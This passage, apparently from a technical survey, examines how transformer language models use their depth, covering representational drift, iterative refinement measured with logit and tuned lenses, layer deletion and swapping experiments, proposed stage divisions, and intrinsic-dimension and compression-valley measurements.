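The evidence for drift is compatible with the neuron result because it mostly concerns whole hidden states, or averages over many of them, rather than single contributions. Suppose an early neuron is the first to represent negation in the residual stream, by adding (3, 0), and a later neuron that also responds to negation adds (0, 4). Their total contribution is (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with (3, 0). A researcher who estimates the direction of negation at each layer will see it rotate by about 53 degrees, although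 neither neuron's vector has changed its meaning.

Normalization makes the change look larger. If each sublayer receives the vector scaled to a length of one, the first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.6, even though no layer has subtracted from it. A probe trained at the early layer to detect negation when that coordinate exceeds 0.8 would miss the negation at the later layer.

The tuned lens's better predictions don't prove that any direction has changed its meaning, because the lens can also add what later layers usually add.

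This explanation has not been tested against the drift results. A test would need to split a concept's direction at each layer into the contributions of individual neurons and attention heads, then check whether the direction rotates because of new contributions or because of a changed response to old ones. Attention heads would need separate treatment because a head can write anywhere in a subspace of many dimensions, not just along one fixed line as a neuron does.

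### Preferred axes and very large values

Although the architecture gives the residual stream no preferred axes, trained models do have them. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes them to Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights in training, after ruling out layer normalization and rounding errors. Adam scales each weight's update by its gradient's typical size, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. For example, a first gradient of (10, 0.1) becomes a step of roughly (1, 1). If the axes were turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient would produce a step along the original first axis. Caples and Neuhaus, who followed up on this hypothesis, note that the stream's coordinates vary widely in scale and call the extreme ones outlier channels.

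In many models, a few coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, often at the first token. These massive activations can make layers look more alike than they are. If two hidden states share one coordinate of 1,000 and their remaining coordinates form perpendicular vectors of length 50, their cosine similarity is still above 0.99. In Pythia-12B, two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the covariance matrices, and Belrose and colleagues had to remove them to see the gradual drift.

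## Does each layer refine the same guess?

In the transformer where researchers have measured this most directly, nearly every layer's update has a tiny component in the direction that improves the next-token prediction. The early "guesses" that a trained lens displays may come from the lens rather than the model.

Iterative inference is the hypothesis that each layer moves the hidden state in a direction that lowers the prediction loss. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers for tabular data, discusses it alongside the circuit hypothesis, in which individual components do specialized jobs along separate pathways. The two are compatible, since a component with a specialized job can still improve the prediction. But under iterative inference one would expect to find a rougher version of the final prediction halfway through the model, while a circuit could leave intermediate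 results that look nothing like it.

### An idea from image recognition

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single blocks from a 110-layer ResNet made of 54 blocks. Most deletions made no noticeable difference, and even swapping blocks raised the error only gradually. A 15-layer network without residual connections, however, fell to chance whichever layer they deleted. The ResNet result conflicted with what most researchers assumed around 2015, that each layer of an image classifier computed a new and more abstract representation, from edges to shapes to objects. If so, deleting a layer should ruin the network, because the next layer would receive a kind of input it had never processed.

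Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed an explanation. ResNets have a few stages, and the size of the representation changes only between stages. Greff and colleagues suggested that the first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and that the other blocks improve the estimate without changing what it is about. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature i after block k, and $A_i$ is the value it is converging to, the estimate should be right on average at every block:

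$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

In a test of this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet, the average error was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. Some shrinking is inevitable because a value can change less when fewer updates remain.

Veit and colleagues argued instead that a ResNet behaves like a large ensemble of shallower networks, so losing some of them does little harm. The signal can go through each block or around it, so a network with 54 blocks contains 2<sup>54</sup> paths from input to output, and deleting ten blocks still leaves 2<sup>44</sup>. Both explanations predict that a ResNet will still work after losing a block, so we can't tell from deletion experiments alone which is right.

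### Why an update might lower the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a more precise form. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to a hidden state h. If a layer adds a small update F, then to first order

$$\mathcal{L}(h + F) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + F \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h)$$

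The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(h)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a negative inner product means that the update lowers the loss.

In the earlier example with two tokens, the hidden state after layer 1 was (1, 2), which gave token B a probability of 0.73. If B is the correct token, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and the gradient is (0.27, −0.27). Layer 2 adds (−0.5, 0.5), so the inner product, which is the first-order estimate of the change in loss, is −0.27. The loss falls by only 0.19 because the update is too large for the estimate to be accurate.

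Applying the formula at every layer gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_0) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l)$$

where $F_l$ is everything that layer l adds, $a_l + m_l$ in a transformer. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it also pushes the sum down. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that residual connections encourage every block to take a step that reduces the loss. The derivation supports something weaker, since training rewards a low total and not a low value for each term. A network could raise the loss for twenty layers and make up for it in the last ten. Whether each layer contributes its share is a question for experiments.

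In the four ResNets that Jastrzębski and colleagues trained to classify small photographs, the cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block, and more strongly so in the later ones. In two of the networks, the first few blocks added updates up to twice as long as the vector they received, and deleting these blocks made performance collapse. The researchers interpreted this as early blocks building a representation and later blocks refining it. The refinement mostly affected borderline predictions. Among images where a shift of less than 10% in probability would change the answer, the next block corrected a large share of the mistakes.

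### The same tests on a transformer

The derivation applies to any network with residual connections. Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia-6.9B, using about 16 million tokens of text. At each of the model's 32 layers, the cosine between the update and the gradient was negative at least 95% of the time, though it never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value. For comparison, they drew 250 random vectors with about 8.4 million dimensions, the same number as the updates and gradients, which cover all 2,048 positions of a text at once. Only 5% of the cosines between the random vectors were below −0.0006, while nearly all the cosines between updates and gradients were.

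Random vectors are a lenient comparison because real updates and gradients are concentrated in certain directions and can therefore align more strongly by chance. But chance would produce positive values about as often as negative ones, so the consistent sign is good evidence that the updates lower the loss.

The cosines are also small. The squared cosine is the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient. For a cosine of −0.05, that share is 0.25%, and the other 99.75% is at right angles to the direction that would improve the prediction fastest. To first order, that part of the update doesn't change the loss, although it can still shift probability among the incorrect tokens. The measurement therefore supports the claim that each layer improves the prediction slightly, but it doesn't show what most of each update is for.

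Belrose and colleagues also deleted each layer of Pythia-6.9B in turn. Only the first was crucial, and deleting any other barely worsened the model's predictions. A third possible explanation, besides the two from image recognition, is that other layers of a transformer make up for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another often compensates. The damage from a deletion can then be much smaller than the layer's normal contribution, so a harmless deletion doesn't show that the layer was making only a small correction. *Is One Layer Enough?* treats this self-repair as evidence for iterative inference, because later layers correct the errors of earlier ones.

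Deletions do more damage on harder tasks. Zhong, Fang and colleagues studied LLaDA-8B in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). LLaDA-8B is a 32-layer transformer that starts from a masked text and fills in the tokens over many passes. The full model solved seven of ten grade-school maths problems. Accuracy averaged 61% with a single layer removed, but fell to 0% without the first four layers, 30% without four middle layers, and 10% without the last four. These differences are large, although the test used only ten problems.

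Zhong and colleagues also report that each layer's update tends to point towards the final hidden state, which they take as evidence of refinement. Some of this alignment is automatic, because the difference between the current state and the final one is the sum of all the remaining updates, including the one being tested. If 16 updates of equal length remained, all at right angles to one another, each would still have a cosine of 0.25 with their sum. Alignment is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

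### Does the loss fall along the way?

A more direct approach is to read a prediction from every layer and see whether it improves. Brothers and colleagues did this with the logit lens, giving GPT-2 XL 330 English idioms without their last word. The median loss fell after almost every layer, both for idioms the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong. This fits the hypothesis well, though a median can hide individual prompts whose predictions get worse at some layers.

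They also suggest that the speed at which a prediction settles reflects the model's uncertainty, but their strongest result concerns the final prediction, not how quickly it settled. The final cross-entropy, measured against the model's own chosen word, averaged 0.43 for correct completions and 1.91 for incorrect ones, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 65% and 15%. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect completion, the incorrect one has the higher cross-entropy 92% of the time, so the final probabilities are a good warning sign for errors on this dataset.

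Belrose and colleagues measured roughly how quickly a model settles on an answer. They defined an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the tuned lens's top answer stops changing. On multiple-choice questions, Pythia-12B tended to need more layers when it had settled on its answer later in training. The rank correlation between prediction depth and how late the model settled was positive on all eleven tasks reported, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. In a 12-layer model examined in *Darkness Visible* (2026), "Lincoln" was the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer on, while "second", in a text about the speed of light, became the top prediction only at the last layer.

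The position of the relevant information in the input also affects refinement. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (2025) had GPT-2 answer questions from several documents and counted the layers between the first correct prediction and the layer where that prediction became final. This number was largest when the relevant document was in the middle of the input.

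*The Hydra Effect* found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely token, so refining a guess can include partly undoing what earlier layers added. Lowering that score can still reduce the loss, because an overconfident prediction is heavily penalized when it is wrong.

### Guess, then refine

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to read the intermediate predictions of GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as these models continued Wikipedia passages. They sorted the top prediction at each layer by how common the token is.

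After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the" and punctuation marks, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of the first layer's predictions of these ten tokens had changed by the last layer, and so had almost all of its predictions of tokens outside the 100 most common. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that the early layers have little context to use, so they predict tokens that are frequent in general, and later layers replace these with tokens that fit the text.

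They also recorded the first layer at which the model's output token held the top rank. For facts, they used questions the model answered correctly.

| Token that Pythia-6.9B finally predicts | Layer where it first ranks first (average, of 32) |
|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | about 20 |
| Answer of one token | about 15 |
| Three-token answer, first token | about 27 |
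| Three-token answer, second token | about 20 |
| Three-token answer, third token | about 12 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use more layers for harder predictions. This is plausible for facts, since "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. The finding that models use more layers for the first token of a longer answer than for a one-token answer is less secure, because it did not hold for wrong answers.

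The result for determiners may follow from the first finding. Suppose the lens produced "the" for every early hidden state. It would then match the model's final prediction from the start whenever that prediction was "the", but would almost never match a noun early. The depths in the table would therefore differ even if the model did not form its determiner predictions early.

Gupta and colleagues then tested questions with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU exam questions with options A to D and film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. In the first half of the layers, the valid options rose to the top of the lens's ranking. In the second half, their order changed until one settled in first place. In Pythia-6.9B, A had an advantage on MMLU in the middle layers, and on average "positive" stayed ahead of "negative" on the reviews until the last layer.

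An activation patching experiment tested for the two phases without relying on the lens. While the model processed an MMLU question, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the hidden state from the same layer for a film review. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. In three of the four models, this change happened close to the layer where the tuned lens first showed the valid options filling the top ranks. In Llama-3-8B, the tuned lens indicated a later layer than the actual change, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked near the top.

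The experiment shows at which layer the hidden state at the last position fixes the type of answer. After an early swap, attention can still collect the options from the MMLU prompt, but after a late swap it no longer does so effectively. However, a late enough swap would carry the other answer with it in any model, whether or not the model had first assembled the options and then compared them. The lens and the patching agree in three models, which is better evidence that the lens tracks something real in the middle layers. This agreement doesn't extend to the common tokens in the first few layers.

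### Whose guess is it?

A tuned lens will produce common tokens from an uninformative hidden state even if the model has made no guess. The lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so if the hidden state contained nothing useful, the lens's best output would always be the average of the final predictions over many texts. Its constant vector $b_l$ can produce this output by itself. The top token would then always be the one with the highest average probability, presumably a very common one, so 100% of the lens's top predictions would be among the ten most common tokens.

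Gupta and colleagues make much the same argument about the model, that a common token is the best guess without context. But the model doesn't have to predict anything at layer 1, because its training loss depends only on the last layer's output, whereas the lens has to produce a prediction at every layer. The logit lens, which isn't trained, shows the opposite pattern, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. It is unreliable there, so this doesn't settle the question either.

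In one of their three replies, Gupta and colleagues argue that an artefact of the lens's training should appear at all layers, since they all use the same loss. This doesn't follow, because the lens would default to common tokens only where the hidden state gave it little information, which happens mainly in early layers.

They also compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with the model's own average, and found that the two matched even in early layers. So the lens doesn't overestimate the probability of common tokens overall, but a lens that had learned only the model's average prediction would also pass this check.

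In their third and most informative check, they trained a new lens in which the token "the" had only a thousandth of its normal weight in the loss. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers, so it's unlikely to appear only because the loss gives frequent tokens extra weight. But the lens could still be raising common tokens as a group. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that GPT-2's token directions encode word frequency along a shared direction, and that a constant in its final normalization pushes predictions towards frequent words. A tuned lens reuses both the token directions and the normalization, so if training raises the scores of other common tokens along that shared direction, "the" will rise with them.

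The checks therefore don't answer the main objection. The early-layer results show that a linear map can extract little about the next token from those layers, but they don't show that the model has represented "the" as a candidate.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, show how much such a map can add. They fitted a linear map to the input embeddings of Pythia-1B, before any layer had run, and its output had a correlation of 0.94 with real bigram statistics, which predict the next token from the current token alone, such as "York" after "New". In Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.62. Information about the next token can therefore be present before the model has turned it into a prediction. Chang and Bergen warn that the tuned lens may be too strong a probe, finding predictions that the model has not made. The same caution applies to *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token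 Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), where a trained lens ranked the final token first about 20% of the time from layer 1 of two models with 32 billion parameters.

Chang and Bergen also found evidence that something like an early guess forms. They measured how far hidden states would have to rotate to match the final layer's. In GPT-2 Large, the first layer reduced this from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. They also searched Pythia-1B for a small set of weights that could produce bigram predictions when all other weights, except the embeddings and normalization, were set to zero. They needed only 0.17% of the weights, and the largest share was in the first MLP. Removing such a set from the full model left it repeating a single common token, while removing an equal number of random weights had almost no effect. These results fit with the first layer's importance in the deletion tests. Still,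 they don't claim that the full model makes bigram predictions in its early layers, because there is no agreed definition of an intermediate prediction.

### Refining a prediction or preparing for one

A layer can be essential to a prediction without improving any guess that a lens could read at that point. Suppose we add a third coordinate that neither token direction uses to the two-token example. If layer 1 adds (0, 0, 1), the scores of A and B stay the same. If layer 2 then adds twice the third coordinate to the second coordinate, B's score rises by 2. A logit lens shows all of the progress at layer 2, although layer 2 would have added nothing without layer 1.

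The gradient test can also miss this distinction, depending on which gradient one uses. The derivation applies the final classifier directly to the hidden state, which makes layer 1's inner product zero. Training computes a gradient that passes through all the remaining layers, and with that gradient the inner product is negative because a larger third coordinate lowers the final loss. Only the direct gradient tests whether a layer refines the current guess, since the training gradient tests whether the layer's update is useful in any way, which would be true of most layers in a well-trained model.

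How quickly predictions improve from layer to layer hints at where preparation outweighs refinement. In the 12-layer model from *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens's top prediction was correct 9.0% of the time after the first layer, 12.6% after the fifth, 34.9% after the tenth and 39.0% at the end. The early layers may be building features that the later ones turn into a prediction, but accuracy would also rise slowly at first if the early layers were simply doing less. Ablation could distinguish these cases by testing whether the later gains shrink when a particular early contribution is removed.

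Some features are unrelated to the guess made at their own position. For example, in "Beats Music is owned by", MLPs add facts at "Music" that become useful only at "by", three words later.

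## Do the layers fall into stages?

The first and last few layers of a transformer do different work from the many layers between them, but most measurements change gradually across those middle layers. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide the layers into three or four stages. The proposed boundaries fall at different depths, mainly because they are based on different measurements.

### Deleting and swapping layers

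Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran GPT-2 and Pythia models on a million tokens of text, each time deleting one layer or swapping two neighbours. A deleted layer adds nothing to the residual stream. To see what a swap does, let $F_l(h)$ be everything that layer l adds to a sequence state h. Layers 10 and 11 normally produce

$$h + F_{10}(h) + F_{11}(h + F_{10}(h))$$

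and after a swap they produce

$$h + F_{11}(h) + F_{10}(h + F_{11}(h))$$

Swapping two layers doesn't change the result if neither layer responds to what the other adds. A harmless swap therefore suggests that the two layers work largely in parallel.

When layers away from the start and end of the model were deleted or swapped, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, measured as the share of tokens whose top prediction stayed the same. Models with more layers kept more of their accuracy, and swapping layers did less damage than deleting them.

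The first layer was crucial in every model, as Belrose and colleagues had also found when they deleted layers of Pythia-6.9B. Deleting it or swapping it with the second layer made the model spread its probability over very many tokens. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in the Pythia models, but GPT-2 kept most of its predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust partly because its training randomly switched off parts of the network (dropout), which encourages redundancy.

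These tests distinguish the layers at either end from those in the middle, but they can't show whether the middle layers fall into separate stages. Neighbouring layers could be interchangeable even if the change across the middle were gradual. Swapping layer 8 with layer 20 would be more informative about stages.

### The four-stage account

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, including some on Microsoft's Phi models, and proposed four stages.

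The first stage is detokenization, which assembles fragments into words and names. It can be recognized because deleting or swapping one of its layers ruins the predictions. Attention heads in early layers also give more weight to the five preceding tokens than later heads do. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, one early head attends from the last token of a four-token word to the earlier ones, most strongly to the first.

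During feature engineering, the model builds up information about the text without yet turning it into a prediction. Probes detect more features as these layers progress, and activation patching has large effects, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction. Attention outputs are larger relative to MLP outputs than they are in later layers.

Prediction ensembling begins about halfway through, when MLPs become more important and "prediction neurons" appear. The output vector of such a neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and barely affects the rest. These neurons are most numerous at about 85% of depth, and as they multiply, the logit lens's prediction rapidly approaches the final one. Lad and colleagues, who compare these neurons to voters, trained classifiers on neuron activations to detect whether the next token was "ing". Groups of neurons did better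 than single ones, and sometimes better than the model, although the classifiers made only a yes-or-no prediction while the model predicted over its whole vocabulary.

In the last few layers, the most common type is the suppression neuron, which strongly lowers the scores of a few tokens. MLP outputs are also largest here. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening, because removing unsuitable candidates can make the prediction more definite, but in some Pythia models the probabilities spread out again at the end.

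Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, saw a similar late reversal in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families. The models read short stories about family relations and had to say how two characters were related. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, how is Elizabeth related to Michael? From about two-thirds of the way through the layers, the logit lens gave family words such as "daughter" a very high probability, but this dipped in the final layers of almost every model. In Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the longest stories reached up to 50% at intermediate layers and fell to 10% at the last. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because the prompt format differed from the one this model was trained on.

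The evidence for a boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling comes partly from the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers. What looks like the start of prediction may partly be the hidden states aligning with the unembedding. The neuron counts are better evidence for a change because they come from the weights rather than from decoded hidden states. But they only cover neurons that act directly on token scores, so they can miss earlier computation that contributes to the prediction.

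### Three geometric phases

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni looked at the tuned lens itself instead of the words it produces. They trained lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and studied how each layer's matrix $M_l$ differs from the identity matrix I, which would leave the hidden state unchanged. They split this difference into

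$$M_l - I = P_l\, \Sigma_l\, V_l^{\top}$$

The columns of $V_l$ are perpendicular directions in latent space, and $\Sigma_l$ contains the strength of the lens's correction along each. The strongest k directions span what the study calls the predictive readout subspace. To find the phases, the study combined results for k equal to 5, 10 and 15% of d.

The next step was to compare the subspaces of neighbouring layers by averaging the cosines of the angles between them. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Two planes that meet at right angles in three-dimensional space share a line, so their cosines are 1 and 0 and their score is 0.5.

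In all eight models, this similarity rose over the early layers, stayed roughly level, and then fell. An automatic method placed one boundary in each half of the model, at a bend in the curve. On average, the three phases took up 19.8%, 59.0% and 21.2% of the layers.

The middle phase accounted for most of the extra layers in deeper models. For each additional layer in Qwen2.5, the middle phase grew by 0.89 of a layer, the first grew by 0.11, and the last didn't grow at all. In OLMo2, the middle phase grew by 0.62, the first by 0.26 and the last by 0.11. Lombardo and colleagues suggest that the first phase introduces candidates for the next token, the middle phase raises one above the others, and the last puts that candidate in a form the unembedding can use. The layer outputs in the last phase were up to ten times as large as earlier ones.

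The evidence for exactly three phases is weaker than these numbers make it seem. Looking for one bend in each half of any smooth, hump-shaped curve will divide it into three phases. The share of tokens for which the lens's top candidate matched the final prediction also rose steadily through all three phases, with no jump at either boundary.

It's also unclear how well the subspace captures where the prediction is. Subtracting the identity matrix leaves only the lens's correction, which leaves out information already in the final format. Near the final layer, little remains to correct, and the strongest directions of a small correction may be mostly noise, which could explain part of the final fall in similarity. The study didn't test its interpretation with interventions.

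### Three ways to measure spread

Other proposals rely on how widely hidden states spread through latent space. For example, if many hidden states with three coordinates each lie evenly around a circle centred on the origin, their intrinsic dimension is 1, because the angle alone locates a point on the circle. But they spread equally along two perpendicular directions, so no straight line contains them all.

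Entropy and effective rank measure this second kind of spread. Put the hidden states in a table with one row each, let $\sigma_j$ be its singular values, and calculate

$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the total squared length that lies along direction j. For the circle, the shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the entropy H is 1 bit. One version of effective rank is $2^H$, which converts the entropy into a number of directions, here 2.

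Stretching the circle tenfold along one direction changes the shares to about 0.99 and 0.01. The entropy falls to 0.08 bits and the effective rank to 1.06, but the intrinsic dimension stays at 1. The measures can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same hidden states.

Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbours. To include twice as many of a point's neighbours, one has to go about twice as far on a line, 1.41 times as far on a plane, and 1.07 times as far in ten dimensions. The ratio is about $2^{1/D}$, where D is the intrinsic dimension, so a ratio close to 1 indicates a high dimension.

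### A peak and a valley in the middle layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used this approach on five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, they collected the hidden states at the last position of each of 10,000 short texts. The estimated dimension was in the tens, far below the 4,096 dimensions of latent space, and peaked in the middle layers. In four models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words of the texts greatly reduced the peak, and untrained models had none.

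Before or during the peak, probes became worse at recovering a text's length. Within the peak, they reached or approached their best accuracy on tasks involving grammar and meaning, such as detecting whether two words had been swapped. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model goes through a "phase transition" to abstract processing rather than only refining its representations gradually. In OPT, both the peak and this change came later, which supports a link between them. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) confirmed the middle peak in more models, some of which had a second peak near the end.

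*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find the opposite. In Pythia, the entropy of the hidden states fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again later. This "compression valley" was much weaker in the bidirectional BERT and in Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

The two results are compatible because Skean and colleagues measured the spread of all positions within one text, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last positions of many texts. A model can bring the positions within each text closer together while moving different texts further apart. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured entropy across the last positions of 10,000 texts and found that it rises in the early layers and falls in the late ones, much like the estimated intrinsic dimension.

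They also argue that the peak can't show a real increase in intrinsic dimension. A network layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, so it can bend a line into a curve but can't make it fill a square. A language model also has only finitely many possible inputs of a given length, so strictly speaking their hidden states are separate points with a dimension of zero at every layer. According to Schulte and Rügamer, the estimates probably reflect how evenly the hidden states spread over different directions. The peak is still a consistent property of trained models, but calling it a peak in intrinsic dimension is misleading.

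The estimates also depend on the choice of texts. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found a higher intrinsic dimension for nouns than for prepositions in Qwen3-8B, but the order reversed when they used 25 words of each type and 400 texts per word. If a sample contains 400 texts ending in "river", the 128 nearest neighbours of one of them may all end in "river" too, and the estimate then reflects how that word varies with context. With only four such texts, it mostly reflects differences between words. Neighbours almost always shared the same word in early and middle layers, but less often in the last ones. A comparison between layers can therefore mix the two kinds of variation, even when the texts stay the same.

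### Mix, compress, refine

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the valley to massive activations at the first position, which usually holds a token marking the beginning of the text. In six models, the vector at that position suddenly became thousands of times longer, typically within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same time.

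One very long vector is enough to produce low entropy. Suppose a text has ten positions whose hidden states are at right angles to one another and each have a length of 50. Their entropy is 3.32 bits. If the first hidden state grows to a length of 1,000 while the other nine stay the same, it accounts for 97.8% of the total squared length, and the entropy drops to 0.22 bits.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing the first layer's MLP output at the first position of Llama-3-8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In some other models, the long vector builds up in several steps, and they had to remove all of them to get the same effect.

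They use this result to divide the layers into three phases. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention mixes information from many positions. In the second phase, which lasts until about 85% of depth, many heads give most of their weight to the first position. Its value vectors are close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing, and mixing nearly stops. In the last phase, the vectors become more equal in length and attention focuses on specific positions, such as the previous token.

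The experiment is strong evidence about what causes the valley, but it doesn't show that the model compresses the meaning of the text. Most of the drop comes from a single vector that is much the same for every text. The valley also depends on architecture. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found a milder valley in models that can scale down the output of attention or reuse information from earlier layers.

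### Which layers represent text best?

Many applications, such as search engines, turn a text into a single vector and compare it with others. This vector often comes from the last layer, but Skean and colleagues found that an intermediate layer worked better on nearly all of 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. The average gain was 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

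Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the same number of tasks and found that the best layers were between 25% and 75% of the way through the model. But next-word prediction from intermediate layers, using the logit lens, kept improving up to the last layer. They suggest that compression helps with classification and search by discarding irrelevant detail, while writing text requires the detail that returns in later layers.

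In more recent tests, the best layers were usually near the end. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained specifically to represent texts. On classification and search tasks, scores rose at first, stalled or dipped at around 40 to 60% of depth, and usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. Probes were also least accurate at identifying the input token around the depth where scores stalled or dipped, so these layers were losing the wording without representing the meaning any better.

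Another of their tests used sets of three sentences, such as "the dog chased the cat", "the cat fled from the dog" and "the cat chased the dog". A good representation should place the first two closest together, although the first and third share more words. When the researchers averaged the vectors over all positions, success on this test also often dipped around the middle layers.

These results make it doubtful that compression explains good representations. In one of the specialized models, the dip appeared even though entropy stayed roughly constant across layers. In BERT, which compresses little, intermediate layers still did better than the last one. A simpler explanation, which Skean and colleagues also mention, is that the last layer is too specialized for the model's training task. That would explain why the last layer does worse without implying that the exact middle is special.

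### Where the boundaries fall

| Proposal | What it measures | Models | Where it changes (share of depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, Lad and colleagues | Deletions and swaps, logit lens, types of neuron | GPT-2, Pythia, Phi | After the first layers, at about 50%, and in the last few layers |
| High-dimensional phase, Cheng and colleagues | Estimated intrinsic dimension across texts | OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo, Mistral | Peak from about 20 to 60%, or 53 to 72% in OPT |
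| Mix, compress, refine, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Entropy within a text, vector lengths, attention | Several families, 410 million to 120 billion parameters | About 20% and 85% |
| Three geometric phases, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* | Directions that a tuned lens corrects most | Qwen2.5, OLMo2 | About 20% and 79% |

In all the proposals, the model first gathers local context, and its last layers put the prediction into a form the unembedding can use. The repeated boundary at 20% is partly a coincidence, because the mixing phase lasts only one layer in some models and the 20% in the geometric study is an average over models that differ considerably. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) also found three phases, by measuring how similar neighbouring layers' hidden states are, and put the first boundary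 at a quarter of the depth.

Studies agree less about the middle layers. Lad and colleagues see a change at the halfway point, where Csordás and colleagues also found a drop in how much each layer contributes. The geometric study and the mix-compress-refine account have no boundary there. Wendler and colleagues used vocabulary scores and token energy to divide Llama-2-70B into three phases, with boundaries at 50% and 88% of its depth. The pattern in the middle layers also varies between models. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the strongest changes in interior layers of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but in Gemma 3 these changes were spread over a broad region and rose and fell several times.

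*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) gives some support for dividing the layers into those that build features and those that use them. It studies a model trained on artificial text with a hidden structure whose statistics can be calculated exactly. Early in training, only the first layers were active, and they relied on the last few tokens. Later in training, the middle layers represented the deepest part of the hidden structure, and the second half of the network refined the prediction. The same check isn't possible on real language, which has no known structure of this kind.

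### Sharp transitions and gradual changes

The clearest sharp transition is the growth of the first position's vector. In a given model, it happens at the same layer for every text, and removing a few MLP outputs prevents it. Most of the other changes take many layers. For example, prediction neurons become more common over much of the second half. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between their stages fuzzy and say that several stages can run at once.

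But a gradual average can hide sharp changes in individual cases. If each token switched abruptly from feature building to prediction, but at a different layer between 10 and 20, the average over many tokens would still rise smoothly. Curth and colleagues found some evidence that the timing varies. In several of the larger models they tested, the correct answer began to emerge a few layers earlier for short chains of family relations than for long ones. A single boundary for the whole model would be wrong for many of those texts, even if each text had a sharp transition.

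## Do later layers compute anything new?

In most of the Llama and Qwen models tested, the second half of the layers mainly adjusts the prediction for the current token, and later tokens make little use of what those layers add. It is less clear whether models use more layers for harder problems, though the study that controlled difficulty most tightly found some signs that larger models do. The pre-norm design causes part of this pattern in the later layers, which is partly why some recent models replace the single residual stream.

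### Why later updates turn the hidden state less

Each sublayer of a pre-norm model receives a normalized copy of the hidden state, so its output depends on the hidden state's direction but not its length. An update therefore affects later sublayers only by changing that direction. As updates accumulate, the hidden state gets longer, so an update of a given length changes its direction less.

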